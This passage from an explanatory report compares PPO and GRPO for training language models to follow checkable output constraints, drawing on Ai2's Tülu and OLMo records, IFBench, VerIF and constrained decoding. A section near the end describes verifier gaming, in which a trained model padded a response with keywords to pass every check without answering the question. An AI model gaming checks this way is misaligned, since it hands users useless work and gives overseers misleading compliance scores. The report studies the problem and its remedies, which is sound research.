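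In mathematics, a developer may reasonably leave an unfinished answer out of training if it reached the length limit. But a JSON object cut off before its closing brace violates the output constraint, so it should stay in training for both the policy and the critic.

The hardest constraint prompts have no close equivalent in these studies. Wei and colleagues kept only mathematics problems that a related model answered correctly between one and four times out of five. An untrained model almost always fails the five-constraint prompts in IFM5, so the rewards used to train a critic are mostly zero and most groups of eight contain no success. None of these experiments shows which algorithm learns better when success is this rare. The comparisons by Wei and colleagues also didn't require a policy to meet several separately checked constraints at once, so they can't show whether either algorithm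 would improve one constraint at the expense of another.

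## What developers' training records show

Some developers have published how they trained their released models on constraints that a script can check. These models are larger, and their training runs longer, than those in most controlled studies. But developers change data, algorithm and settings together between releases, so the evidence is observational. The most useful records come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its data and code and later switched from PPO to GRPO.

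### PPO in Tülu 3

Ai2 released Tülu 3, a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, in November 2024. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues describe the training in *Tulu 3* (2024). It began with supervised fine-tuning, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The last stage was RLVR with PPO on about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, and half were ordinary instructions with added constraints of the same types that IFEval tests.

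A response received a reward of 10 if it passed its check and 0 if it failed. If it reached the length limit without finishing, it received a penalty of −10.

The critic started as a copy of a reward model, a network that scores how much a judge would like a response. In a test on GSM8K, this worked better than starting the critic from the DPO model, but the team didn't report the same test for constraint prompts. Training the 8B reward model took 9 hours on eight GPUs and the PPO run took 65 hours, so preparing the critic added about 14% to the PPO training time.

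IFEval scores rose only slightly, from 81.1% to 82.4% for the 8B model and from 82.6% to 83.2% for the 70B model. These gains amount to about seven and three more prompts out of 541, and both are smaller than the standard error of a difference between two such scores, which is about 2.3 points. The team also picked the 8B checkpoint partly by its IFEval score, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. The earlier DPO stage had raised the 8B model's score far more, from 72.8% to 81.1%.

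PPO could have raised compliance further, since some 8B runs reached 84.8% on IFEval, but those runs tended to do worse on other benchmarks. At 70B, a higher learning rate sometimes made the KL divergence explode early in training and lowered the average score. The final run used a low learning rate and stayed close to its starting point, which may explain why its IFEval score hardly changed.

### A small critic for a 405-billion-parameter model

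Ai2 repeated the recipe in January 2025 on the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. A critic of the same size would have required a lot of compute, so Ai2 used one with 8 billion parameters, about 2% of the policy's size. *Tulu 3* doesn't report how well this critic predicted rewards.

According to Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), each iteration took about 550 seconds to generate responses, 25 to copy the new weights to the generating GPUs and 1,500 to train. Training took 72% of the time and occupied 240 of the 256 GPUs. PPO's main advantage in the efficiency studies is that it needs fewer responses, which would have saved little generation time here. Ai2 named larger critics and GRPO as options for future work.

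Ai2 left the constraint prompts out of the final run. In early runs they "did not help much", and Ai2 found that training on the MATH dataset alone worked better at this model size. Ai2 hypothesizes that larger models are better suited to complex tasks that need specialized data. Alternatively, the model may already have met most of the training constraints, which would leave few failures to learn from.

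The 405B model's IFEval score rose from 85.0% to 86.0% during reinforcement learning without constraint prompts, according to Ai2's documentation page *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*. The two smaller models gained about as much with constraint prompts, so a rise of this size is weak evidence that rewarding constraints had any effect.

### The switch to GRPO in Tülu 3.1

On 12 February 2025, Ai2 released Tülu 3.1, an 8B model that starts from the same DPO checkpoint as Tülu 3 and differs only in the last training stage. In *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3.1-8B*, Ai2 attributes the improvement to the switch from PPO to GRPO and "further hyperparameter tuning". The published settings show that much besides the algorithm changed.

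| | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 16 |
| Responses per batch | 224 | 768 |
| Prompts, counting repeats | Up to 100,000 | 92,160 |
| Total responses | Up to 100,000 | 1,474,560 |
| Gradient steps | Up to about 1,800 | 3,840 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷, falling | 5 × 10⁻⁷, constant |
| Reward for an unfinished response | −10 | 0 |
| IFEval | 82.4% | 83.9% |
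| MATH | 43.7% | 47.8% |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 85.5% | 81.2% |

The two runs used a similar number of prompts, but the GRPO run trained on at least 14 times as many responses. The IFEval gain of 1.5 points amounts to about eight prompts. The gain in mathematics is larger, and the safety score fell by 4.3 points. The runs differ in so many ways that we can't attribute the mathematics gain or the safety drop to GRPO's lack of a critic.

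The KL penalty's coefficient fell from 0.05 with PPO to 0.01 with GRPO, but most of this difference comes from how the rewards were scaled. PPO's reward for success was 10, so its penalty was as strong as a coefficient of 0.005 would be with a reward of 1. GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which makes its 0.01 equivalent to at most 0.005 on the same scale. The two penalties are therefore about equally strong on prompts where the policy succeeds half the time, and GRPO's is weaker on the others.

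Ai2's guide to its training code, *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, describes a later implementation that roughly reproduces Tülu 3.1 in less time on half as many GPUs. The guide attributes the speed-up to packing responses together more efficiently, so it doesn't come from GRPO itself.

### The critic in OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is a family of models that Ai2 trained from scratch. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports PPO for the 7B and 13B models and GRPO for the later 1B and 32B models. OLMo 2 and Tülu together provide eight before-and-after scores on IFEval.

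| Model | Algorithm | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | PPO | 81.1% | 82.4% | +1.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B | PPO | 82.6% | 83.2% | +0.6 |
| Tülu 3 405B | PPO, no constraint prompts | 85.0% | 86.0% | +1.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | PPO | 73.0% | 72.3% | −0.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | PPO, three runs in a row | 80.2% | 82.6% | +2.4 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | GRPO | 81.1% | 83.9% | +2.8 |
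| OLMo 2 1B | GRPO | 67.1% | 70.1% | +3.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | GRPO | 83.8% | 85.6% | +1.8 |

(These are "loose" scores, which also accept a response that passes only after small edits, such as removing its first line. The share of outputs that a developer could use unedited may be lower.)

The GRPO runs gained 2.5 points on IFEval on average, and the four PPO runs with constraint prompts gained 0.9. This weakly favours GRPO, but the GRPO runs came later, and the OLMo models among them started from different fine-tuning data. The 13B model's result is also hard to interpret. Its first PPO run left mathematics scores lower than Ai2 wanted, so Ai2 did two more runs, one on GSM8K and one on MATH, which may have contributed to its IFEval gain.

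Ai2 later retrained OLMo 2 7B with GRPO and got a better model. Ai2 says this is mostly because the original used PPO, which "may suffer" because its critic was initialized from a general reward model. Ai2 suggests initializing the critic from an outcome reward model instead, which predicts whether a response is correct.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that a general reward model made the best starting point, because that test compared it only with the DPO model. A general reward model could easily score a fluent lamp description highly even if it contains "cheap", and PPO would have to unlearn that preference while already using the critic's predictions. Ai2's explanation is plausible, and controlled studies have also found that critic training matters a great deal, but Ai2 reports no PPO run with the better starting point. The comparison also measures overall performance, not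 constraints specifically.

### Larger gains in Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, Ai2 kept GRPO but changed much of it. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists seven changes:

- Every token in the batch counts equally in the loss, so a long response has more weight than a short one.
- The upper clipping limit is higher, which lets unlikely tokens become more common faster.
- Advantages are no longer divided by the group's standard deviation.
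- A capped weight corrects for small differences between the probabilities that the generation software and the training software calculate for the same token.
- The loss no longer includes a KL penalty.
- Training leaves out zero-variance groups.
- The algorithm keeps sampling until groups with mixed rewards fill the batch.

The IFEval results for Instella-MoE look quite different from those for Tülu 3. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for the 7B reasoning model after each training stage. The model scored 81.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 77.3% after DPO and 90.4% after reinforcement learning. About a third of the last gain recovered what the model had lost during DPO, but the remaining 8.5 points are still well beyond sampling error.

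Longer training helped too. VentureBeat quotes Ai2 as saying it continued the 32B model's run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which added more than four points on IFEval. The extra training took about 113,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2,880 for Tülu 3's whole 70B run. Any comparison between the two generations of models is therefore also a comparison between very different amounts of training.

### A stage devoted to constraints in Instella-MoE

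Instella-MoE, a model from the chipmaker AMD, has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues devoted a separate reinforcement learning stage to constraints, using 29,800 prompts from Ai2's Olmo 3 dataset. In each of the 1,400 training steps, the model generated eight responses to each of 64 prompts.

The reward is ten times the fraction of constraints met, a partial-credit scheme from an earlier recipe called IF-RLVR. A response gets no reward unless it contains a properly formatted block of reasoning. Ai2, which uses a similar rule, explains that if format were rewarded separately, the only correctly formatted response in a group of wrong answers would get the same advantage as a correct answer. Ai2 found that this made response lengths fluctuate on unsolved prompts and destabilized training.

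Liu, Ranjan and colleagues made the same seven changes to GRPO as Olmo 3. (A further fix, specific to this type of model, makes training send each token through the same parts of the network as generation did.)

Without the division by the standard deviation, near misses count for less. If one lamp description meets all four constraints and three others meet three each, the rewards are 10, 7.5, 7.5 and 7.5, and the successful response has an advantage of 1.9. If the other three earn nothing, its advantage is 7.5. Ordinary GRPO would assign 1.73 in both cases. In the tool-calling experiment with GDPO, GRPO without the division failed to learn the output format because a larger reward outweighed the format reward. That problem is less likely here, since the constraints share one scale and the format is a gate.

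Here is how the scores changed. AIME 2025 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Stage | IFEval | AIME 2025 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.5% | 71.4% | 94.7% |
| DPO | 77.1% | 73.2% | 94.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on constraints | 84.1% | 65.2% | 92.1% |
| Distillation (final model) | 83.7% | 73.4% | 94.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised the IFEval score by seven points but made the model worse at mathematics, possibly because it was trained only on constraints. Olmo 3 also dropped the KL penalty, but its AIME 2025 score rose slightly during reinforcement learning on a broader mix of tasks. The team didn't test whether training only on constraints caused the decline in mathematics.

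To keep the gain without the damage, the team went back to the DPO model and trained it on its own responses with two frozen teachers. The constraint-trained model judged responses to constraint prompts, and the DPO model judged everything else. Each token's advantage is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives "cheap" a probability of 0.10 and the constraint-trained teacher gives it 0.01, the word's advantage is −2.3, while tokens to which both models give similar probabilities have an advantage of about zero. This method can single out the offending word, which a group average can't do, but a developer first has to train the teacher with GRPO.

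Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE both scored about 77% on IFEval before reinforcement learning. Both were then trained using GRPO, with similar changes to the algorithm and constraint prompts from the same dataset, but one reached 90.4% and the other 84.1%. This 6.3-point gap is larger than any difference between PPO and GRPO in Ai2's earlier records, so differences in base model, data mixture and training length can easily hide the effect of the algorithm.

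### Adoption of GRPO and the remaining critics

The records show that developers can run either algorithm as the last stage of training for a released model, and that PPO worked at 405 billion parameters once the critic was small enough. GRPO removes the work of training a reward model and a critic, and every later model in these records that was trained on constraints used it. But this evidence comes from only two developers, and AMD's team borrowed its prompts and much of its method from Ai2. Their choices show that GRPO is convenient and good enough, but not that it satisfies constraints better than a well-run PPO would.

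A critic could save more GPU time when responses are long. Instella-MoE's responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long, and generating them used 16 of the 24 GPUs, compared with 16 of 256 for Tülu 3 405B.

Some researchers still use critics. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a "counter-current" of research, including work by ByteDance's Seed team, that repairs the critic instead of removing it. The closest recent training record is *T1* (2026), which used PPO with a full-size critic to train models for long tasks in a computer terminal. Those tasks aren't output constraints, but the record shows how much care training a critic can take.

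T1's critic trained for a full pass through a set of tasks before the policy's first training step, and its learning rate was 15 times the policy's. In runs with a 27B model, raising that ratio from 10 to 20 increased the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11. A score of 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average, so at −39 the critic did far worse than guessing the average.

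Tülu 3's published PPO settings list a single learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁷, which may also have applied to the critic. T1's critic was trained at 50 times that rate, and on verifier results from the start. The PPO runs that Ai2 replaced with GRPO may therefore have had a much weaker critic than developers can train today.

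## Tests on unseen constraints and the limits of trained compliance

Most of the scores the developers reported came from IFEval, and Tülu 3's training prompts used the same constraint types that IFEval tests. A model could score well on IFEval by learning only those 25 types. The shop would see it fail the first time it asked for a different type of constraint, such as a description in which no two sentences start with the same word.

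Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to test models on unseen constraints. It has 58 constraint types that IFEval lacks, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. A Python function checks each one. The team attached the constraints to 300 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its prompt. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

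IFBench mainly tests new constraints rather than many constraints at once. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that 256 of its prompts have one constraint and 44 have two. *LIFT* (2026) classifies IFBench's constraints as global, meaning they apply to the whole response, whereas the shop's word limit applies only to one field of a JSON object.

### How far GRPO training carries over

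Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraint types for training. Their recipe, IF-RLVR, adds constraints of these types and IFEval's to ordinary instructions and skips contradictory combinations. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. GRPO samples 16 responses per prompt, and the reward is a weighted sum of the constraints met. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

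| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

The standard error of a difference on IFBench is about four points, so gains of 15 to 28 points are clear evidence that training carries over to new constraints. But the trained Tülu model still fails 55% of the IFBench prompts, compared with 8% on IFEval. Part of that gap comes from difficulty rather than novelty, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose hard constraints. They also designed the training types to teach basic skills such as counting and copying, so the test constraints rely partly on skills covered in training.

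Variety in training helped. Prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than prompts with at most three, even though no IFEval prompt has more than three and no IFBench prompt more than two. The range of numbers in the constraints also mattered. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits below 20 than one trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, or better. The shop should therefore train on many different word limits, even if it only ever uses a 20-word limit.

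Starting from a base model and letting it reason before answering also seems to help. Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.7% on IFBench this way, eight points more than the instruct version, though the runs differed in other settings, including a much higher length limit.

*SEIF* (Ren, He et al., 2026) generates harder prompts automatically. One model is rewarded for writing instructions that a second model fails to follow, and the second model then trains on them with GRPO. After three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.6% on IFEval, compared with 75.9% when the difficulty stayed fixed and 73.9% before training. The 2.7-point difference between training with increasing and fixed difficulty is about one standard error.

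### Preference training on the same prompts

Verifiers can also supply the response pairs for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled responses from five models and paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. This left 31,751 prompts, on which they trained the same models with DPO and with GRPO.

| Starting model | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after fine-tuning | DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
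| Tülu 3 8B after fine-tuning | GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | More DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

GRPO was about nine or ten points better on familiar constraints, but its lead on unseen ones is within sampling error.

GRPO's 30.6% is also far below the 44.6% it reached from the same checkpoint in the main experiment. The filter probably explains much of the gap, because it admitted a prompt only if one of the five models had already met all its constraints. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% to prompts with five. GRPO doesn't need a correct response in advance, so it can normally train on the harder prompts that the filter removed.

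The original Tülu 3, which Ai2 trained from that checkpoint with PPO, scores 28.9% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for GRPO on the full IF-RLVR data. However, GRPO scored barely higher than PPO when trained on a narrower set of prompts. The choice of training prompts therefore seems to matter more for unseen constraints than the choice of algorithm, although nobody has trained PPO on the full IF-RLVR data to confirm this.

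### IFBench scores in 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a 294-question version of IFBench five times per model. Its *IFBench Benchmark* lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. In May, Ai2 (2026) reported 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and between 54.3% and 58.6% for the leading Claude models, although Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index.

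Ai2's article argued that IFBench had not saturated. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index for saturation because it no longer separated the leading models well enough, although even the best model still fails about one response in six.

IFBench's constraints have been public since 2025, so developers may have trained on them or on similar ones. A high score in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that a model follows constraints in general than the same score would have been when the benchmark was new. A low score can also reflect a reasonable tradeoff, since some models prioritize the task over an awkward constraint.

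### Passing every check with a bad answer

The empty lamp description passes all four checks, and GRPO can train a model to write text like it. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' prompts asked what price cut would maximize a flower shop's profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several keywords, including "shoulder". Their trained model filled its response with repetitions of the highlighted keywords instead of solving the problem. This is verifier gaming, a form of reward hacking in which the model satisfies the check without fulfilling its purpose.

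When GPT-4.1 judged how well responses answered the prompts with the constraints removed, it rated responses from before the training higher on both IFEval and IFBench. This evidence is ambiguous because obeying a constraint can itself make a response worse. A tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice, for example, is bound to be a worse recipe. The drop in Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, from 33.5 to 21.3 is harder to explain this way, because most of those prompts carry no constraints of this kind.

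*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) finds that models trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following still tend to show high compliance but low response quality. It also notes that Artificial Analysis and several developers report only the compliance score.

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy adds a general reward model. If $V$ is the reward from the verifiers and $S$ the reward model's score, the final reward is

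$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7, \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7, \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0. \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6, but IFBench fell to 30%, losing about three quarters of the gain on unseen constraints. The paper calls the loss in instruction following slight, which is much more accurate for IFEval (86.1%) than for IFBench. This run was also shorter and used eight responses per prompt instead of 16, so the reward model may not be the only cause of the drop.

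When a prompt has several constraints, the formula can score a description that breaks one above a description that meets them all. Suppose each of the lamp prompt's four constraints is worth one point. A dull description that meets all four scores 3.5, while a charming one that contains "cheap" scores 4. The developer could avoid this by giving the bonus only when the description meets every constraint.

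### A judge for what code can't check

*VerIF* uses code to check the hard constraints and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to judge only the soft ones. Each check gives 1 if all its constraints hold and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two. The training data has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints are soft. GRPO again samples 16 responses per prompt.

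The ablations started from Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning.

| What the reward checks | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63% |
| Hard constraints by code, soft ones by QwQ-32B | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72% |
| All constraints by QwQ-32B | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70% |
| Only soft constraints, by QwQ-32B | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73% |
| Only hard constraints, by code | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59% |
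| Hard by code, soft by Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9% | 48.5% | 71% |

Surprisingly, the code-only run had the lowest IFEval score of the trained models, even though scripts can check every constraint in IFEval. *VerIF* suggests that ignoring the soft constraints discards most of the training signal. Judging everything with QwQ-32B lowered the IFEval score by only 2.8 points, about one standard error. However, rewards in the runs without code checks rose faster than the test scores would justify, possibly because a model can exploit a judge more easily than a script.

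The CFBench column probably shows a soft success rate, which is the share of individual constraints met. *VerIF* reports 74% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, close to the 72% of individual constraints that the model met in a later study by another team. In that study, the model met all constraints on only 38% of prompts.

The Tülu model's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0 after *VerIF*'s training, whereas IF-RLVR's training lowered AlpacaEval performance. But *VerIF* started from a much weaker model, and the two models ended at about the same level. *VerIF*'s other model, a distilled reasoner, fell from 16.6 to 15.5. The judge may protect quality, but these figures don't establish that it does.

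A judge also requires a lot of compute. Eight GPUs took about 180 seconds to score a batch of 512 responses, roughly 2.8 GPU-seconds each, and this scoring took up 80% of every training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts took 120 seconds on one GPU, and the policy trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval. Because scoring uses so much compute, PPO's ability to learn from fewer responses could matter, but *VerIF* tested only GRPO.

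### Instruction following and reasoning

Models that reason well often follow instructions badly. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solves 51.2% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves only 7.2%. But on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scores 61.7% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 73.9%.

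Their method improves a reasoning model without a stronger model as teacher or judge. They first turn each instruction with five constraints into five versions, with one through five constraints, so that even a weak policy succeeds on some of them. They check the hard constraints with code and the soft ones with a small classifier trained on the model's own responses. If the fourth constraint is a warm tone, they use the response to the four-constraint version as an example of a warm tone and the response to the three-constraint version as an example without one.

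This labelling needs few resources, and it agreed closely with human annotators. It wouldn't work for the shop's ban on the word "cheap", because most descriptions avoid the word whether or not the prompt bans it. The classifier scored a group of five responses in 0.3 seconds. QwQ-32B took 35.7 seconds, but its rankings were closer to human rankings.

GRPO then trained the model on these prompts together with about 6,400 mathematics and science questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B changed as follows.

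| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7% | 71.7% |
| FollowBench, hard satisfaction rate | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| ComplexBench (constraints not in training) | 55.2 | 60.7 |
| Collie (constraints not in training) | 25.2 | 27.0 |
| Average of six reasoning and knowledge tests | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 38.7% | 36.0% |

The unchanged average suggests that a model can gain compliance without losing much reasoning ability, although both AIME scores fell slightly. The mathematics and science questions in the training data may have protected that ability, since Instella-MoE, which was trained on constraints alone, got worse at mathematics. Ren and colleagues didn't test their method without those questions, so this remains a guess.

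Their ablations support checking hard constraints with code. When the classifier scored everything, the Collie score fell to 20.1, below its level before training.

### Constrained decoding step by step

Unlike training, constrained decoding can rule out invalid output, and it works on any model whose token probabilities the software can access. For example, the output might have to be an object with one key, "dimmable", whose value is true or false. Before the model generates each token, the software determines which tokens could still lead to a valid object and sets the probability of every other token to zero.

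| Output so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` |
| `{` | `"dimmable"` |
| `{"dimmable"` | `:` |
| `{"dimmable":` | `true` or `false` |
| `{"dimmable":true` | `}` |
| `{"dimmable":true}` | end of output |

(Real tokens don't line up so neatly with JSON's symbols. One token may cover both the brace and the quotation mark, so the software has to test every token in the vocabulary against the grammar.)

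In the fourth row, the mask allows more than one token. Suppose the model gives `true` a probability of 0.30, `false` 0.10 and `"unknown"` 0.55, with the rest spread over other tokens. The mask removes everything except `true` and `false`, and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. Three times out of four, customers will read that the lamp is dimmable, even though `"unknown"` was the most likely answer before masking. The JSON is valid either way. Allowing `null` as a third value would fix this case, but no grammar can check whether the lamp is dimmable.

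The guarantee also holds only if generation finishes. An output that reaches the length limit before the closing brace is still invalid, which may be why constrained decoding fell just short of 100% in the recipe experiment.

A grammar can express more than brackets. In principle it could encode all four of the lamp prompt's constraints, including the word limit and the ban on "cheap". But the mask doesn't plan ahead. Once the text has 18 words, only "Order today." may follow, whatever came before:

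```
{"title": "Arc Desk Lamp", "text": "A slim steel lamp for your desk with three brightness levels, a weighted base, a braided cable and Order today."}
```

Training and constrained decoding work well together, because a model that has learned to aim for 20 words would rarely need the decoder to intervene. No practical grammar can enforce constraints such as a friendly tone or an accurate summary.

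### Training on schemas instead

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier findings that constrained decoding can lower output quality, particularly with complex schemas. (A schema formally describes which keys and values a JSON object may contain.) Instead of constraining decoding, they train the model to follow schemas.

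SchemaBench draws on about 40,000 real JSON schemas, averaging over 35,000 characters each. It has three generation tasks. The first requires only an object that fits the schema. The second adds plain-language instructions, such as encoding "penguin dog cat" in base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. A grammar can restrict a field to base64's characters, but it can't ensure that the encoding is correct unless the developer writes the answer into the grammar. The third task requires the model to insert a string full of special characters without breaking the JSON.

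| Model | Schema only | Custom formats | Special characters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 33.1% | 12.0% | 36.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 74.6% | 46.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 78.7% | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 61.6% | 37.1% | 61.1% |

The test schemas don't appear in the training set, so the model learned more than the specific formats it was trained on. But nearly one output in ten still fails the simplest task. Lu and colleagues also compared their method only with fine-tuning, not with constrained decoding. Transfer to function calling was mixed. On the live part of the Berkeley benchmark, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning by 17 points for the 8B model but trailed it by seven for a 3B model.

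The paper's algorithm counts as a group-relative method here because its baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The paper describes the algorithm as PPO, and the policy update does use PPO's clipping.

Two additions made the reward easier to learn from. One gives partial credit for the share of tokens that are valid. The other lets the model reason about each value in JSON comments, which the validator ignores. After 10,000 samples, a 3B model that started at 28.5% reached 31.2% with the plain reward, 35.6% with partial credit and 44.9% with comments. A strict JSON grammar would forbid those comments, so a developer who uses one should let the model reason first and apply the mask only to the final object.

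### What 99% compliance leaves over

Suppose training brings the shop's model to a hard success rate of 99%. A catalogue of 1,000 lamps will contain about 10 unusable descriptions. If failures are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are usable is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. For a 95% chance of a catalogue with no failures, the model could fail only about once in 19,500 descriptions. The shop can use the statistical tests for violation thresholds to estimate its failure rate, but not to find the unusable descriptions.

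The shop can use the verifier it already has from training to check every description before publishing it, and generate a new one whenever the check fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average number of attempts is $1/p$, and the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$.

| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts | Attempts for a 99.9% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
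| 99% | 1.01 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 5% | 20 | 135 |

At a 99% success rate, resampling adds 1% to the amount of generation, and a limit of two attempts reduces the expected number of failures in the catalogue from 10 to 0.1. At 5%, resampling is too wasteful, since it takes an average of 20 responses to get one that passes. Training starts to save computation overall somewhere between these rates, because it is done once, while resampling adds computation for every output. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% saves an average of 0.89 responses per description. A small GRPO run that samples 24,000 responses would make up for that generation after about 27,000 descriptions, not counting the computation used to update the weights.

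The table's figures hold only if a prompt that failed once is no harder than any other, which is usually false. *VerIF* found that two models did over 20% better on IFEval with 64 attempts than with one, so extra attempts help. But before training, most groups of eight responses on IFM5 contained no full success, because the model nearly always failed on some prompts. If the shop's 10 failures all come from lamps whose names include "cheap", resampling may never fix them.

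Asking a model to revise an existing answer to meet a constraint may work better than asking it for a new one. In one version of IFBench, the model sees an unconstrained answer and must revise it to meet a constraint. After IF-RLVR training on single-turn prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7% on this version and 45.9% on the ordinary one. Revising text that already answers the question is plausibly easier, though the two versions may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

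Resampling is subject to every error the verifier makes. If the model complies 99% of the time and the verifier misses one violation in 20, about one broken description in 2,000 will get through. The verifier also accepts the empty lamp description on the first attempt. A language-model judge could catch that one, but running it may take more compute than writing 20 words.

The shop also needs a limit on attempts. If it withholds any description that still fails after, say, five attempts, it can guarantee that nothing it publishes breaks a coded constraint, whether the model was trained with PPO or GRPO. A person will have to write the descriptions for a few lamps.
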